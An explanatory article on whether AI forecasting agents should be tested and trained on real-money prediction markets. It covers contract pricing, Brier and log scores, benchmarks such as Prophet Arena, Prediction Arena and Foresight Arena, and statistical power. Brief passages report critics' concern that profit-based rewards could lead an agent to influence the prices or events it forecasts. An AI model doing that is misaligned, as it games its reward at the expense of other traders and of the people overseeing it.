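# Should AI forecasting agents be trained and scored on live real-money prediction markets?

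## Prediction markets, scoring rules and the ways to test an AI forecaster on them

A prediction market is an exchange where people buy and sell contracts on future events. A contract usually pays $1 if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise, so traders read a price of 60 cents as a probability of roughly 60%. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives in the United States, calls these "event contracts". The CFTC's *Prediction Markets* (2026) gives the standard rationale for them, which is that prices pool what many traders believe. An early prediction market ran on a computer network at the University of Iowa during the 1988 presidential election.

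An AI forecasting agent is a language model, with search and other tools, that gives probabilities for future events or trades on them. Language models now forecast well enough that researchers compare them with markets and with expert human forecasters. Prediction markets suit this work because they supply a steady stream of questions that nobody can answer yet, so a model cannot have memorised the answers. Each question also comes with a crowd's probability for comparison and eventually receives an official answer. Researchers and developers disagree about whether an agent should only state probabilities on these questions or should trade on them with real money, and whether anyone should train it on the results.

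Kalshi and Polymarket dominate the business. Kalshi received a CFTC licence in November 2020 and opened in 2021. Unlike the academic markets before it, it does not limit stakes. Polymarket runs its largest exchange offshore and says it blocks American users, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Prediction Markets* (2026). It has also bought a smaller, CFTC-approved exchange that can serve them.

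Both have grown very fast. Exchanges registered with the US regulator traded a little over $25 billion in total in 2025, according to the CFTC's *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026). The investment firm a16z crypto put trading across prediction markets at a record $123.6 billion in October 2026 alone, according to Basis Desk's *Prediction Markets Hit Record $123.6B October Volume* (2026). That figure is notional volume, which normally counts each contract at its full payout, so less cash than that changed hands.

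Most of the money is on sport and other entertainment. According to the Congressional Research Service, sport made up roughly 87% of Kalshi's volume and 38% of Polymarket's in the year to February 2026. *What We Learned About Prediction Markets From Robinhood’s Q3 Earnings* (Gouker, 2026) reported that about $68 billion of the roughly $142 billion traded on Kalshi in the third quarter of 2026 involved parlays, which are bets that pay only if several things all happen. The 2026 US midterm elections drew a total of $2.7 billion on the two exchanges (Radde, 2026, *How the 2026 Midterms Played Out on Kalshi and Polymarket*). An essay in Asterisk (2026) counted 2,821 markets on risks such as wars, epidemics and bank failures, and the median one had $82,000 of trading. The questions that researchers would most like to ask a forecaster often attract few traders.

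### How a yes/no contract works

*Makers or Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) describes a Kalshi contract on whether US consumer prices would rise by more than 0.3% in April 2025. On 7 May, six days before the official figure came out, a Yes contract cost 32 cents and a No contract cost 72 cents. Yes would pay $1 if inflation was above 0.3%, and No would pay $1 otherwise.

Someone who wanted Yes could accept the 32-cent offer and own the contract at once, or post an offer to buy at, say, 30 cents and risk that nobody would take it. Because a Yes and a No together always pay exactly $1, an offer to buy Yes at 30 cents is also an offer to sell No at 70 cents. Kalshi calls the trader who posts an offer the maker and the trader who accepts it the taker.

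In this market the bid, the highest price any maker was offering to pay for Yes, was 28 cents. The ask, the lowest price at which anyone could buy Yes immediately, was 32 cents. The 4-cent gap is the spread, and it is why the prices of Yes and No on the screen add up to more than a dollar. A person who bought both would pay $1.04 for a certain $1.

The market's probability therefore depends on which price is used. Kalshi displayed 28%, the price of the last trade. Analysts usually take the midpoint between bid and ask, as the Asterisk essay does, which here was 30%. A buyer would have paid 32 cents, or 32%. Anyone who compares an AI forecaster with the market has to pick one of these prices, and when few people trade and the spread is wide, that choice can affect the result as much as the forecast does.

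The market also had little liquidity, which is the amount a trader can buy or sell without moving the price. Only 105 Yes contracts, worth $33.60, were on offer at 32 cents, with another $3,336 worth at 33 cents. A buyer who wanted more than 105 would have used up the offers at 32 cents and moved the ask to 33.

Kalshi members always trade with other members, never with the exchange, according to Kalshi's *Who are you trading with?* Before fees, one member's gain is therefore another's loss. At a sportsbook, by contrast, the bookmaker sets the odds itself. Most Kalshi members are individuals. Some act as market makers, who post offers on both sides and hope to earn the spread. One participant, Kalshi Trading, is a separate company that, according to Kalshi, gets no private information from the exchange. An AI agent's earnings depend on who trades against it as well as on how good its probabilities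 are.

Resolution is the official decision on whether the event happened. The contract names in advance the source used to decide this (for an inflation contract, the government's published index), and the exchange pays out on that basis. A trader who buys at 60 cents and sells at 70 a week later, before resolution, makes 10 cents whether or not the event happens, so traders can profit from price changes as well as from the event's outcome.

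Trading fees reduce a forecaster's returns. In a filing with the CFTC, Kalshi gave its general fee as 0.07 × C × P × (1 − P) dollars, where C is the number of contracts and P is the price in dollars. The total is rounded up to the next cent, and there is no charge at settlement. River Markets, a vendor, listed the same formula for takers in mid-2026, with a rate for makers about a quarter as high. Before rounding, a taker's fee per contract peaks at 1.75 cents when the price is 50 cents and falls to 0.63 cents when it is 10 or 90 cents. Some markets, often those on special events, have different charges, according to Kalshi's *Fees*. On Polymarket's US exchange, takers paid only 0.10% of the purchase price as of April 2026, and makers received a rebate at the same rate, according to Polymarket's *Trading Fee Schedule*.

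### Grading a probability without a trade

A researcher can also leave the trading out, ask the forecaster for a number and grade it once the answer is known. The commonest grade is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast p and the outcome o, where o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Lower Brier scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25 on every question. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for AI forecasters, uses this score because it is "strictly proper", meaning that a forecaster does best on average only by reporting exactly what it believes.

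The proof is short. Let q be the probability of the event. With probability q the event happens and the score is (1 − p)²; with probability 1 − q it does not, and the score is p². The expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2pq + q

= (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term does not contain p, so the forecaster cannot change it. The squared term is zero when p = q and positive otherwise, so the expected score is lowest when p = q. If q is the forecaster's own belief, the forecaster therefore expects its best score from reporting that belief honestly.

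All of this assumes that the forecaster's report does not affect q, the probability of the event. If it does, q(1 − q) also varies with p, and the conclusion no longer follows.

Because of the leftover term, even a perfect forecaster has an expected Brier score of 0.25 on a fair coin and 0.0475 on an event with a true probability of 95%. A low average may only mean that the questions were easy, so Brier scores allow a fair comparison only between forecasters who answered the same questions.

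The logarithmic score is the main alternative. It is −ln p if the event happens and −ln(1 − p) if it does not, and again lower is better. Machine-learning researchers call it cross-entropy, as Levy (2025) does in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*. On the same assumption about q, the expected score, −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p), is lowest where q/p = (1 − q)/(1 − p), which again means p = q. The logarithmic score penalizes confident mistakes more heavily than the Brier score does. A forecaster who says 99% and is wrong gets a Brier score of 0.98, close to the worst possible score of 1. The logarithmic score for the same mistake is 4.6, and it grows without limit as the forecast approaches certainty.

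A proper scoring rule favors honest forecasts on average over many questions, but a single result can mislead badly. In Levy's example, the right probability of a die landing on six is 1/6, yet if a six comes up, a forecaster who said 100% scores better than one who said 1/6.

### One forecast under both systems

Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 70% chance and the ask price for a Yes contract is 60 cents. It can report 70% and be scored on that forecast, or buy one contract and hold it until the market resolves.

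| | Brier score | Logarithmic score | Profit on one Yes contract, before fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| The event happens | 0.09 | 0.36 | +40 cents |
| The event does not happen | 0.49 | 1.20 | −60 cents |
| Average, if 70% is right | 0.21 | 0.61 | +10 cents |

The expected profit is 0.7 × 40 − 0.3 × 60 = 10 cents. For a contract bought at price a, with true probability q of paying out, it is q(1 − a) − (1 − q)a = q − a. Kalshi's general taker fee at 60 cents is 1.68 cents a contract, ignoring rounding. The fee reduces the expected profit to 8.32 cents and raises the break-even probability from 60% to 61.68%.

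That formula does not include the forecaster's probability p, which affects profit only through the decision to buy or sell and how much. If one forecaster believed 70% and another 95%, and each bought a contract at 60 cents, both would make 40 cents if the event happened, but their Brier scores would be 0.09 and 0.0025. If the event did not happen, both would lose 60 cents, but their Brier scores would be 0.49 and 0.90. A forecaster whose belief lies between the bid and the ask has no reason to trade at either price, so it may have no profit or loss to measure, although a scoring rule can still grade its forecast.

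Trading profit and the Brier score also measure an advantage over the market differently. Expected profit rises in proportion to the gap between the market price and the true probability, while the Brier advantage rises with the square of that gap. If a contract sells for 60 cents and the true probability is 70%, buying it yields an expected profit of 10 cents, but a forecast of 70% has an expected Brier score only 0.01 better than the 0.22 for a forecast of 60%.

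### Four arrangements

Testing or training an AI "on prediction markets" can mean any of four things, which differ in whether the AI's output can affect the market or the event being forecast.

Scoring probabilities on market questions involves no trading. Karger and colleagues designed ForecastBench to release 1,000 questions every two weeks, some from Polymarket and similar sites and others from public datasets. Teams have 24 hours to submit their models' probabilities. Until a market question resolves, the benchmark grades each forecast by its squared distance from the previous day's crowd forecast; afterwards it uses the actual outcome. Because the models place no orders, their forecasts can affect the market or the event only if a person reads them in time and acts on them. An agent with tools for sending email or posting online could also affect the event through those tools, but that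 is true under any of the four arrangements.

Paper trading is simulated trading at real market prices. The agent issues an order, and software looks up the current price and records the trade in a private ledger. The order never reaches the exchange, so it cannot affect the market or, through the market, the event. This isolation makes the trading somewhat less realistic. In the inflation market above, a ledger that let an agent "buy" $1,000 of Yes at 32 cents would credit it with contracts that nobody was selling at that price. There is also no way to determine from a ledger whether a real trader would have accepted an offer that the agent posted. Play-money markets such as Manifold differ from paper trading because real people take the other side and an agent's orders move a public price. FutureSearch, an AI forecasting company, put its agents on a play-money market in January 2024, as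 its head recounts in Asterisk.

An agent that trades with real money affects the market by design. Each order adds an offer to the book or removes one, and other traders can see the change and respond. An order doesn't directly affect inflation or an election, but its effect on the price may reach people who can, because newspapers increasingly quote market prices. The agent also has a financial stake in the outcome. If it holds 10,000 Yes contracts bought at 60 cents, it stands to gain $4,000 or lose $6,000.

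Training differs from all of these because it uses the results to change the model. In outcome-based reinforcement learning, the model's forecasts are scored against what happened, and training makes the kinds of answer that scored well more frequent. The target can also be a market price. Levy also trained models to match current Polymarket prices on the exchange's 512 highest-volume questions, to avoid the luck in single outcomes. Those models never placed an order, so "trained on Polymarket" can describe a system with no contact with the exchange. The source of the reward determines what the model's output can influence. The output can't influence events that are already over, but if the reward is profit from live trading, it can influence everything that a real-money trader can, and training reinforces whatever behaviour made the money.

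Supporters of real-money trading argue that it is the best test because an agent that profits has found errors in prices that other people backed with their own money. Others would score probabilities without money, arguing that profit mixes forecasting skill with luck, bet sizing and the skill of other traders, while a proper scoring rule grades the forecast itself. Critics of both approaches warn that any reward for accuracy, in dollars or points, can also reward an agent for influencing the price or event it is supposed to predict.

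## The case for real-money trading as the test

Most of the people who argue for trading as the test have built such a test themselves. In *Prediction Arena*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six language models real accounts on Kalshi and set out the case at length. The events being forecast have not happened yet, so no model can have seen the answers. A trader who agrees with the market price makes nothing, so an agent profits only by being right where the crowd is wrong. An overconfident agent loses money on its mistakes.

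### Questions without an answer key

Most AI benchmarks are fixed lists of questions with known answers. Those answers often end up in models' training data because developers train on so much of the internet. Researchers call this contamination. Haifeng Xu, who leads a benchmark of live forecasting questions called Prophet Arena, told the University of Chicago, "You can't memorize tomorrow's news, because it hasn't happened yet."

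A cheaper method would be to ask about past events and hope that the model doesn't remember them. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, the Prophet Arena team (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) asked models what had happened in 100 old Kalshi events from before each model's training cutoff. GPT-5 was right about every economic and political event it claimed to remember, while Llama 4 Scout and Gemini 2.5 Flash were wrong about almost all the weather and political events they claimed to recognise. A test on old questions would still partly measure memory, by an amount that varies with the model and topic.

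Researchers who study trading have the same worry about backtests, which run a strategy on historical prices. *LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) therefore tested 21 models on live prices for 50 days, with one portfolio of 15 US stocks and funds and another of ten Polymarket contracts. At each step, a model saw prices, news and its own holdings, then chose what percentage of its money to put in each asset. Models that ranked higher on LMArena, a leaderboard where people vote on chatbots' answers, did not necessarily trade better. The portfolios were simulated, and Yu and colleagues assumed that trades of this size would hardly affect real prices.

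Contamination is a good reason to test agents on unresolved questions, but avoiding it doesn't require betting real money. ForecastBench, Prophet Arena and LiveTradeBench all get the same protection without placing real orders. The case for real-money trading therefore has to rest on the other two claims.

### Being right where the crowd is wrong

A forecaster can match the market's Brier score, which may be very good, by copying the market price, but a trader who agrees with the price has no reason to trade. Zhang and colleagues regard this as the main advantage of profit as a measure. In their example, buying a contract at 99 cents and being right is almost no evidence of skill, while buying at 20 cents and being right is a sign of skill, because most of the money was on the other side. FutureSearch tells its customers more briefly that "over enough trades, better accuracy wins."

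Prediction market prices are hard to beat. Semafor's *Kalshi banks on its predictions’ accuracy* reported in August 2026 on a study by Kalshi's own researchers, who found an average Brier score of about 0.09 three months before a market closed and 0.02 just before it closed. An agent that made steady profits against prices like these would demonstrate forecasting skill that a good score on easy questions does not.

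The claim about overconfidence needs more care. Since the profit on a single contract doesn't depend on the buyer's probability, losses punish overconfidence only if the more confident trader bets more. The Kelly criterion, a standard betting formula from 1956, gives the stake that makes money grow fastest in the long run. For a contract at price a and a believed probability p above that price, the stake as a share of the trader's money is

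f = (p − a) / (1 − a)

At a price of 60 cents, a trader who thinks the event is 70% likely stakes 25% of the account, and one who thinks it is 95% likely stakes 87.5%. If p is the trader's probability and a is the price in dollars, the account is multiplied by p/a if the event happens and by (1 − p)/(1 − a) if it doesn't. If the right probability is 70%, then over many such bets the first trader's account grows by about 2.2% a bet and the second's shrinks by about 26% a bet, even though both bought the right side.

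If a trader follows the Kelly criterion exactly and there are no fees or spread, the growth of the account is a proper score measured against the market. When the event happens, the logarithm of the account changes by ln p − ln a, which is the market's logarithmic score minus the trader's own (lower scores are better). The same holds when the event doesn't happen. Zhang and colleagues make a similar comparison with the logarithmic market scoring rule, an automated way of running a market that rewards each trader for improving the price. But Kalshi only matches its members' orders, and the agents in Zhang and colleagues' test chose their own stakes, under a cap that would have ruled out both of the bets above.

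Real accounts also rule out the impossible trades that a paper ledger may record. Zhang and colleagues found that the exchange often rejected their agents' orders because nobody was selling at the price the agent wanted. A careful simulation can exclude some of these trades. In February 2026 FutureSearch built a simulated $100,000 Kalshi portfolio and counted only the contracts that were on offer. It forecast 153 markets and chose 24 positions, but only eight filled completely, and about half the money stayed unused. It disagreed most with the market over whether SpaceX would launch more than 12 times that month, which it put at 45% against a market price of 6%. It wanted $4,167 worth of those contracts but could find only $60 worth to buy.

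The best argument for a real account is that no simulation can show how other traders would have reacted to the orders. Zhang and colleagues also describe models as "under real financial pressure", which is harder to accept because the money belonged to the researchers, and a model instructed to maximise profit receives the same kind of prompt whether the balance is real or simulated.

### Prophet Arena: simulated bets at Kalshi prices

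Prophet Arena involves no trading, though it is often mentioned alongside the trading benchmarks. The software collects 20 new events a day from Kalshi, choosing for popularity and variety. A search agent gathers recent news on each event, and every model receives the same summary and the current Kalshi prices. Each model then gives a probability for every contract under the event, with a short explanation, and the software scores the probabilities once the event resolves.

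Yang and colleagues analysed 72,136 yes/no markets from 1,367 events that resolved before 11 October 2025. Sport made up 76% of the events. They left out forecasts made within three hours of resolution, because by then success depends mostly on who gets the news first.

They report the Brier score, calibration error and market return. Calibration error is the average gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened. If a model assigns 80% to many events, about 80% of them should happen. For market return, they imagined betting $1 on each market, on whichever side looked like better value given the model's forecast and the prices. A return of 1 means getting the dollar back.

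| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error | Return per $1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.184 | 0.042 | 0.943 |
| Grok 4 | 0.189 | 0.043 | 0.864 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.194 | 0.041 | 0.909 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.197 | 0.067 | 0.883 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.219 | 0.060 | 0.805 |
| Kalshi prices | 0.187 | 0.069 | 0.899 |

All five models were better calibrated than the market. GPT-5's Brier score was slightly better than the market's, but the difference was much smaller than the margin of error (±0.006 on each figure). The models could see the market's prices, so matching its score was not difficult. Several models beat the market when they forecast far ahead, but as resolution approached, market prices reflected news faster and became more accurate than their forecasts.

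None of the five models would have made money. GPT-5, the best, would have lost 5.7 cents on each dollar. In Yang and colleagues' figures, only GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 beat the market baseline on return, and the margins of error overlap, although they write that the leading commercial models beat it consistently. The betting rule is also harsh, because it places a dollar on every market, including those where the model agrees with the price and so has no advantage.

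OpenAI's o3-mini gave Toronto's football club a 30% chance of winning a match when the market price implied 11%. Toronto won, and a bet on the club would have returned nine times the stake. Researchers at the University of Chicago cite this as a sign that some models can find an edge. But one win cannot show whether 30% or 11% was the right number, because a team with an 11% chance still wins about one match in nine.

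### Prediction Arena: six models with $10,000 each

Arcada Labs, some of whose researchers are also at Harvard, ran Prediction Arena from 12 January to 9 March 2026 and gave each of six models its own $10,000 Kalshi account. Every 15 to 45 minutes, software showed each model the current prices, its own portfolio, its recent results and a summary of the patterns behind its wins and losses. The model could search the web, keep notes and trade.

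The prompt told the models to maximise profit and described two methods. They could bet on the outcome and hold the contract until it resolved, or trade on price movements and close the position before then. The prompt called the second method "market-making", although the models could only accept existing offers and so paid the spread on every trade. On Kalshi they chose from 29 series of contracts that the researchers had picked, on subjects such as share indices, the Oscars and New York's daily high temperature.

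The software prevented any agent from borrowing or putting more than 15% of its account into one market, measured by what it had paid. Zhang and colleagues call the 15% cap a compromise between keeping one bad bet from ending the experiment and letting a model bet heavily when it correctly estimates a 90% chance for a contract priced at 60 cents.

They ranked the models by account value, counting open positions at the current bid:

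V = C + Σ (Q × B)

Here C is cash, Q is the number of contracts held in each position and B is that contract's bid price. An agent starts with $10,000 and buys 1,000 contracts at 50 cents when the bid is 48 cents. It now has $9,500 in cash and contracts valued at $480, so its account falls to $9,980 as soon as it trades. Between resolutions, an agent's rank therefore depends on quoted prices as well as on outcomes.

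All six models lost money on Kalshi. From 9 February they also traded on Polymarket, where they could search the whole exchange for markets.

| Model | Kalshi, to 14 Feb | Kalshi, to 9 March | Polymarket, 9 Feb to 9 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | −7.2% | −16.0% | −0.09% |
| Grok 4.20 (checkpoint) | −4.4% | −20.0% | −1.85% |
| GPT-5.2 | −11.9% | −20.5% | −0.42% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −7.2% | −25.9% | −2.68% |
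| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | −25.3% | −30.5% | −1.81% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −26.8% | −30.8% | no trades |
| Mean | −13.8% | −24.0% | −1.1% |

Zhang and colleagues emphasize that the models lost an average of 22.6% on Kalshi but only 1.1% on Polymarket over the same four weeks, 9 February to 9 March. The Kalshi figure doesn't fit their own table. The average account ended at about $7,605, so a 22.6% loss would mean it held about $9,830 on 9 February. It would then have had to fall by 12% in five days to reach the $8,620 that the table implies for 14 February. That is hardly possible, because the worst session they record for any account was a fall of 9%, Claude never lost more than 2.64% in a day, and two of the accounts had been losing heavily for some time.

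The 22.6% figure most likely covers all 57 days, because it is exactly the mean loss over that period for the five models other than Grok 4.1 Fast, which made no trades on Polymarket. From 14 February to 9 March, the average Kalshi account lost about 12% of its value. The models still did worse on Kalshi than on Polymarket, but the gap was roughly half what the paper reports. They also traded far less on Polymarket, with 481 trades in four weeks compared with 2,916 in eight weeks on Kalshi, and an account that holds only cash loses nothing. The results contain at least one other mistake, since the largest peak-to-trough fall listed for GPT-5.2 is 18.4%, although its account finished 20.5% below its starting value.

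Only five of the 29 Kalshi series were about weather, but daily temperature contracts resolve quickly, and they made up between 71% and 97% of each model's settled positions. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that on Kalshi the benchmark became largely a test of weather forecasting. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well these models judge elections or wars. Even Claude Opus 4.5, which had the broadest record, had only 15 settled political positions.

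When a large share of bets is on one subject, many can also lose together. Grok 4.20 was 15.5% ahead on 6 February after 17 good days. On 11 February several related positions settled against it within a few hours, and the account dropped from $10,196 to $9,279.

The paper offers some evidence that the ranking reflects forecasting ability. Grok 4.20 won 51.9% of its settled positions and Grok 4.1 Fast won 15.4%, while the amount of research a model did was unrelated to its results. But win rates are a rough guide, because a trader who buys only 10-cent contracts should expect to lose nine times in ten and can still make money.

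Zhang and colleagues claim that live trading supplies a ground truth that "cannot be gamed or overfitted", and that account values cannot be manipulated through prompt engineering or contamination. They also say their agents could not materially influence market prices, because the positions were small compared with the markets' liquidity.

### Newer models and newer results

Developers have since replaced all six models. Zhang and colleagues tested four successors from 6 to 9 March, but only in paper trading. On Kalshi, GPT-5.4 gained 1.22% on five trades, and Claude Opus 4.6 finished almost where it started. On Polymarket, Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 6.02% and Claude Opus 4.6 lost 10.06%. As the researchers acknowledge, three days of simulated trades prove nothing either way.

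AI forecasters have improved a great deal since the first of these tests. The forecasting site Metaculus runs a regular contest between AI systems and professional forecasters, scored without money. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the ten best AI systems, combined as a team, trailed the professionals by 20 points a question in the second quarter of 2025 and by 0.26 points in summer 2026, a gap too small to distinguish from chance. The losses in Prediction Arena are therefore poor evidence of how well a current system would trade.

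Later results from real-money trading on prediction markets are limited. In *Beyond Forecasting*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) connected a language model to fixed rules for choosing bets, sizing them and limiting losses, and ran it on a live Polymarket account. By the time they wrote, it had made $53.92 from 20 predictions and had $251 in open positions. They also replayed the system's archived forecasts under five betting rules. With identical probabilities, the results ranged from a loss of 55.5% to a gain of 15.9%, or $131, which came from the researchers' own rule.

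Larger experiments exist in other markets. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) covers 3,505 agents that traded their users' own cryptocurrency for 21 days in February and March 2026, and a second group that made mostly simulated trades over the summer. Neither group showed any ability to predict which way prices would move. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026) tested six stock-trading agents. Some beat an index fund, but a simple trend-following rule made more than any of them, and a year of trading was too short to tell most of the models apart. Stocks and prediction markets differ in many ways, but if a year of stock trading can't separate most models, Prediction Arena's ranking, based on 57 days of trading mostly weather contracts, deserves little confidence.

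### Profits that forecasting companies report

Companies that sell AI forecasts report the most impressive profits. In July, Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* about founders he had met at a prediction-market conference. One said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Another said his company was beating the stock market by 25% and had beaten Kalshi and Polymarket by similar margins. Alexander wrote that he believed them.

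The second claim matches FutureSearch, which says publicly that it is beating the stock market. On 5 August 2025 the company forecast the finances of every firm in the S&P 500, then made simulated bets on the shares that looked cheap and against those that looked expensive. FutureSearch reported that by May 2026 this portfolio was earning 21% a year more than market movements would explain. A later table from FutureSearch, covering at least twelve months, has no figure above 13.2% on the same measure. The table leaves out commissions and the cost of borrowing shares, which a real investor betting against 231 companies would have to pay. FutureSearch says its Kalshi portfolio from February was also simulated, with "No real trades."

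The first claim comes from Preseen, a two-founder company in San Francisco. Agarwal (2026) gives a slightly different account in *Better Forecasts, Better Decisions*, saying that Theo Summer, one of the founders, turned $35 into roughly $1.9 million on Kalshi over seven months, "before any of this was a company". Agarwal led the first investment in Preseen, so he isn't an independent source. He doesn't say which seven months, or whether an AI chose the trades, placed them or merely helped. Alexander elsewhere describes the gain as 100,000-fold, but $35 to $2 million is about 57,000-fold.

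Luck alone could explain how someone turned $35 into $1.9 million on Kalshi. If every bet were fair and nobody had any skill, the chance of doing so would be at most 35 in 1.9 million, or about 1 in 54,000, because a higher chance would make the average result worth more than $35. Fees lower the chance further. It would therefore take at least 54,000 attempts of $35 each to produce one such winner on average. Together, 54,000 attempts would cost about $1.9 million, a tiny sum on an exchange where people trade billions of dollars a month. Fewer attempts would be needed if some traders had skill, or if we counted every large win that people would have found worth retelling, whatever the exact amounts.

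Nobody knows how many people or agents have tried and failed, and the losers have no reason to publicise their results. Most traders lose money. The Motley Fool's *Do stocks beat prediction markets?* (2026) reported that more than 82% of Polymarket accounts lost money in 2025. The Business Index newsletter's *A Handful of Gen Z Traders Are Winning Big on Kalshi* (2026) reported that over 70% of Kalshi traders lost money across six months. According to CBS News' *Most Polymarket users lost money betting on the U.S. midterms, report finds*, more than half of the accounts that bet on the 2026 elections lost money. These counts include people as well as software.

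A developer can also run several agents, or the same one several times, and report only the best run. Prediction Arena shows how much that could matter. Before the main test, Grok 4.20 traded on Kalshi under a code name for 23 days and made a 10.9% profit. It lost 20% over the next 57 days. Zhang and colleagues reported both runs, but a company that wanted customers could have stopped after the first.

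Preseen's tournament results are better evidence than the $1.9 million. According to Agarwal, its forecasting system came first out of 164 in a Metaculus tournament in autumn 2025 and third out of 1,283 in the site's spring 2026 cup. It then won another Metaculus contest, the first time an AI had beaten a field of humans there. Outsiders set the questions and kept the scores, the rankings include everyone who entered, and the system didn't have to place any bets.

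## The case for scoring probabilities without money

Tournaments like the ones Preseen entered grade forecasters' probabilities with a scoring rule. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, prefer this method and criticise Prediction Arena for measuring profit. A trader's profit depends on its timing and stake sizes as well as its probabilities. An agent with good probabilities can lose money through bad timing, and one that bets heavily on near-certain events can make money even if its probabilities are no better than the market's.

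An agent can make money by luck even when its expected profit is zero. Suppose it buys one contract on each of 20 unrelated events at 95 cents, and 95% is the right probability for all of them. Its expected profit is zero, but there is a 36% chance that all 20 contracts pay out, which would leave it a dollar ahead with a perfect record.

### A good forecast that loses money

Suppose the bid on a contract is 58 cents and the ask is 62, so the midpoint is 60 cents. A forecaster correctly believes that the event is 62% likely. To buy one contract, it has to pay 62 cents plus Kalshi's general fee, which is 1.65 cents at that price and which the exchange rounds up to 2. The forecaster spends 64 cents and gets back 62 on average, so it loses an average of 2 cents.

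The agent could offer to buy at 61 cents and wait, but its result would then depend on whether anyone sold to it, and the people willing to sell might know something it doesn't. A sensible agent therefore doesn't trade. Its forecast would still get a better expected Brier score than the market's 60%, as it should, though only by 0.0004.

Bet size matters more to this argument than fees, because an analyst can add the fees back. The clearest evidence is the replay by Wang and colleagues, in which the same forecasts made or lost money depending only on the betting rule. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov instead cite the gap between Prediction Arena's losses on Kalshi and Polymarket, but this evidence is weaker because the published figures probably overstate the gap.

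### How Foresight Arena works

Foresight Arena is a benchmark in which agents forecast without trading. Each round has about seven yes/no questions from Polymarket, which the organisers pick for heavy trading and recent price movement. An agent can read the market descriptions and price histories and search the web before giving a probability for each question.

The agents submit their forecasts through a public blockchain in two steps. Before the deadline, an agent publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of its probabilities combined with a secret random number. Nobody can recover the probabilities from the fingerprint, so rivals can't copy them. After the deadline, the agent publishes the probabilities and the secret number, and software checks that together they produce the same fingerprint, so nobody can alter a forecast then.

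Nechepurenko and Shuvalov say that an agent's owner therefore can't report its record selectively. This is true of a single agent, but anyone with a blockchain address can enter, so a developer could run ten agents under ten addresses and advertise only the best one, just as a trader could with ten accounts.

Each agent receives a Brier score and an "Alpha Score", which is the market's Brier score minus the agent's. The benchmark uses the midpoint price at the deadline as the market's forecast. A positive Alpha means the agent forecast better than the market, and an agent that submits the midpoint price gets an Alpha of zero.

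### How many questions it takes

Luck affects both methods, and ruling it out can take more than 1,000 bets. Suppose an agent buys 50-cent contracts that really pay out 53% of the time. Its expected profit is 3 cents a contract, but each bet wins or loses 50 cents, so the standard deviation of a single result is about 50 cents. After n independent bets, the standard error of the average (the typical distance between the average and the truth) is 50/√n cents. By a common convention, luck is ruled out only when the average is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. An average profit of 3 cents reaches that threshold when 3 = 1.96 × 50/√n, which is after about 1,070 bets.

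With 1,070 bets, the agent still has only about a 50% chance of passing the test, because its luck will be worse than average half the time. Researchers usually aim for 80% statistical power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real edge, which takes about 2,180 bets here. The six models in Prediction Arena each made about 490 Kalshi trades, many of them on related events.

Scoring the probabilities doesn't remove this problem. If b is the market price, p is the forecast and o is the outcome (1 or 0), the Alpha Score on one question is

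(b − o)² − (p − o)² = 2(p − b) × [o − (p + b)/2]

The expression in square brackets is the profit on a Yes contract bought halfway between the market price and the forecast. The Alpha Score is the result of an imaginary bet whose size increases with the gap between the forecast and the market price. If the agent above forecasts 53%, the halfway price is 51.5 cents, so its average gain per imaginary contract is 1.5 cents instead of 3. Reaching 1.96 standard errors then takes four times as many questions, or about 4,270.

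On a real exchange the comparison is less favourable to trading. Kalshi's taker fee of 1.75 cents would cut the 3-cent edge to 1.25 cents, and the agent would then need about 6,150 bets. Scoring has a practical advantage because questions are cheap. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov estimate that a seven-question round costs 10 to 30 cents in model fees for Claude Opus 4. Scoring also uses every question, including those where an agent would not have traded, and all agents answer the same ones.

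Their own power analysis uses this formula for the number of forecasts needed:

n ≥ (2.487/α)² × 4q(1 − q)(b − p)²

Here α is the true Alpha Score and q is the probability of the event. The constant 2.487 corresponds to a test only for agents that beat the market, with 80% power and a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the events are toss-ups and the agent differs from the market by 15 percentage points, detecting an edge of 0.02 takes 348 forecasts, or 50 rounds of seven. Detecting an edge of 0.01 takes 1,392 forecasts, or 199 rounds.

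The number of forecasts needed rises from 348 to 1,392 only if the disagreement stays at 15 points while the edge shrinks, which means the agent is increasingly overconfident. If an agent's probabilities are exactly right, its edge equals the square of the disagreement, and halving the edge only doubles the number of forecasts needed, from about 310 to 620.

### The 50-round trial

Between January and April 2026, five language models and a program that guessed at random each forecast about 350 questions. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov split the resulting Brier scores with a formula that the meteorologist Allan Murphy published in 1973:

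Brier score = uncertainty + calibration error − discrimination

Uncertainty depends only on the questions, and is 0.25 when half of the events happen. Calibration error is the measure Prophet Arena reports, but with the gaps between stated probabilities and actual frequencies squared. Discrimination measures how well the forecasts separate events that happen from events that don't. Statisticians usually call it resolution, which is unrelated to the resolution of a contract.

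Suppose half of 100 events happen. A forecaster gives 80% to 50 of them, of which 35 happen, and 20% to the other 50, of which 15 happen. Its probability for each group is 10 points too extreme, so its calibration error is 0.1², or 0.01. The groups' actual frequencies, 70% and 30%, are each 20 points from the overall 50%, so its discrimination is 0.2², or 0.04. Its Brier score is 0.25 + 0.01 − 0.04 = 0.22. A forecaster who said 50% every time would be perfectly calibrated, but its forecasts wouldn't separate likely events from unlikely ones.

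| Forecaster | Brier score | Alpha Score (± standard error) | Calibration error | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
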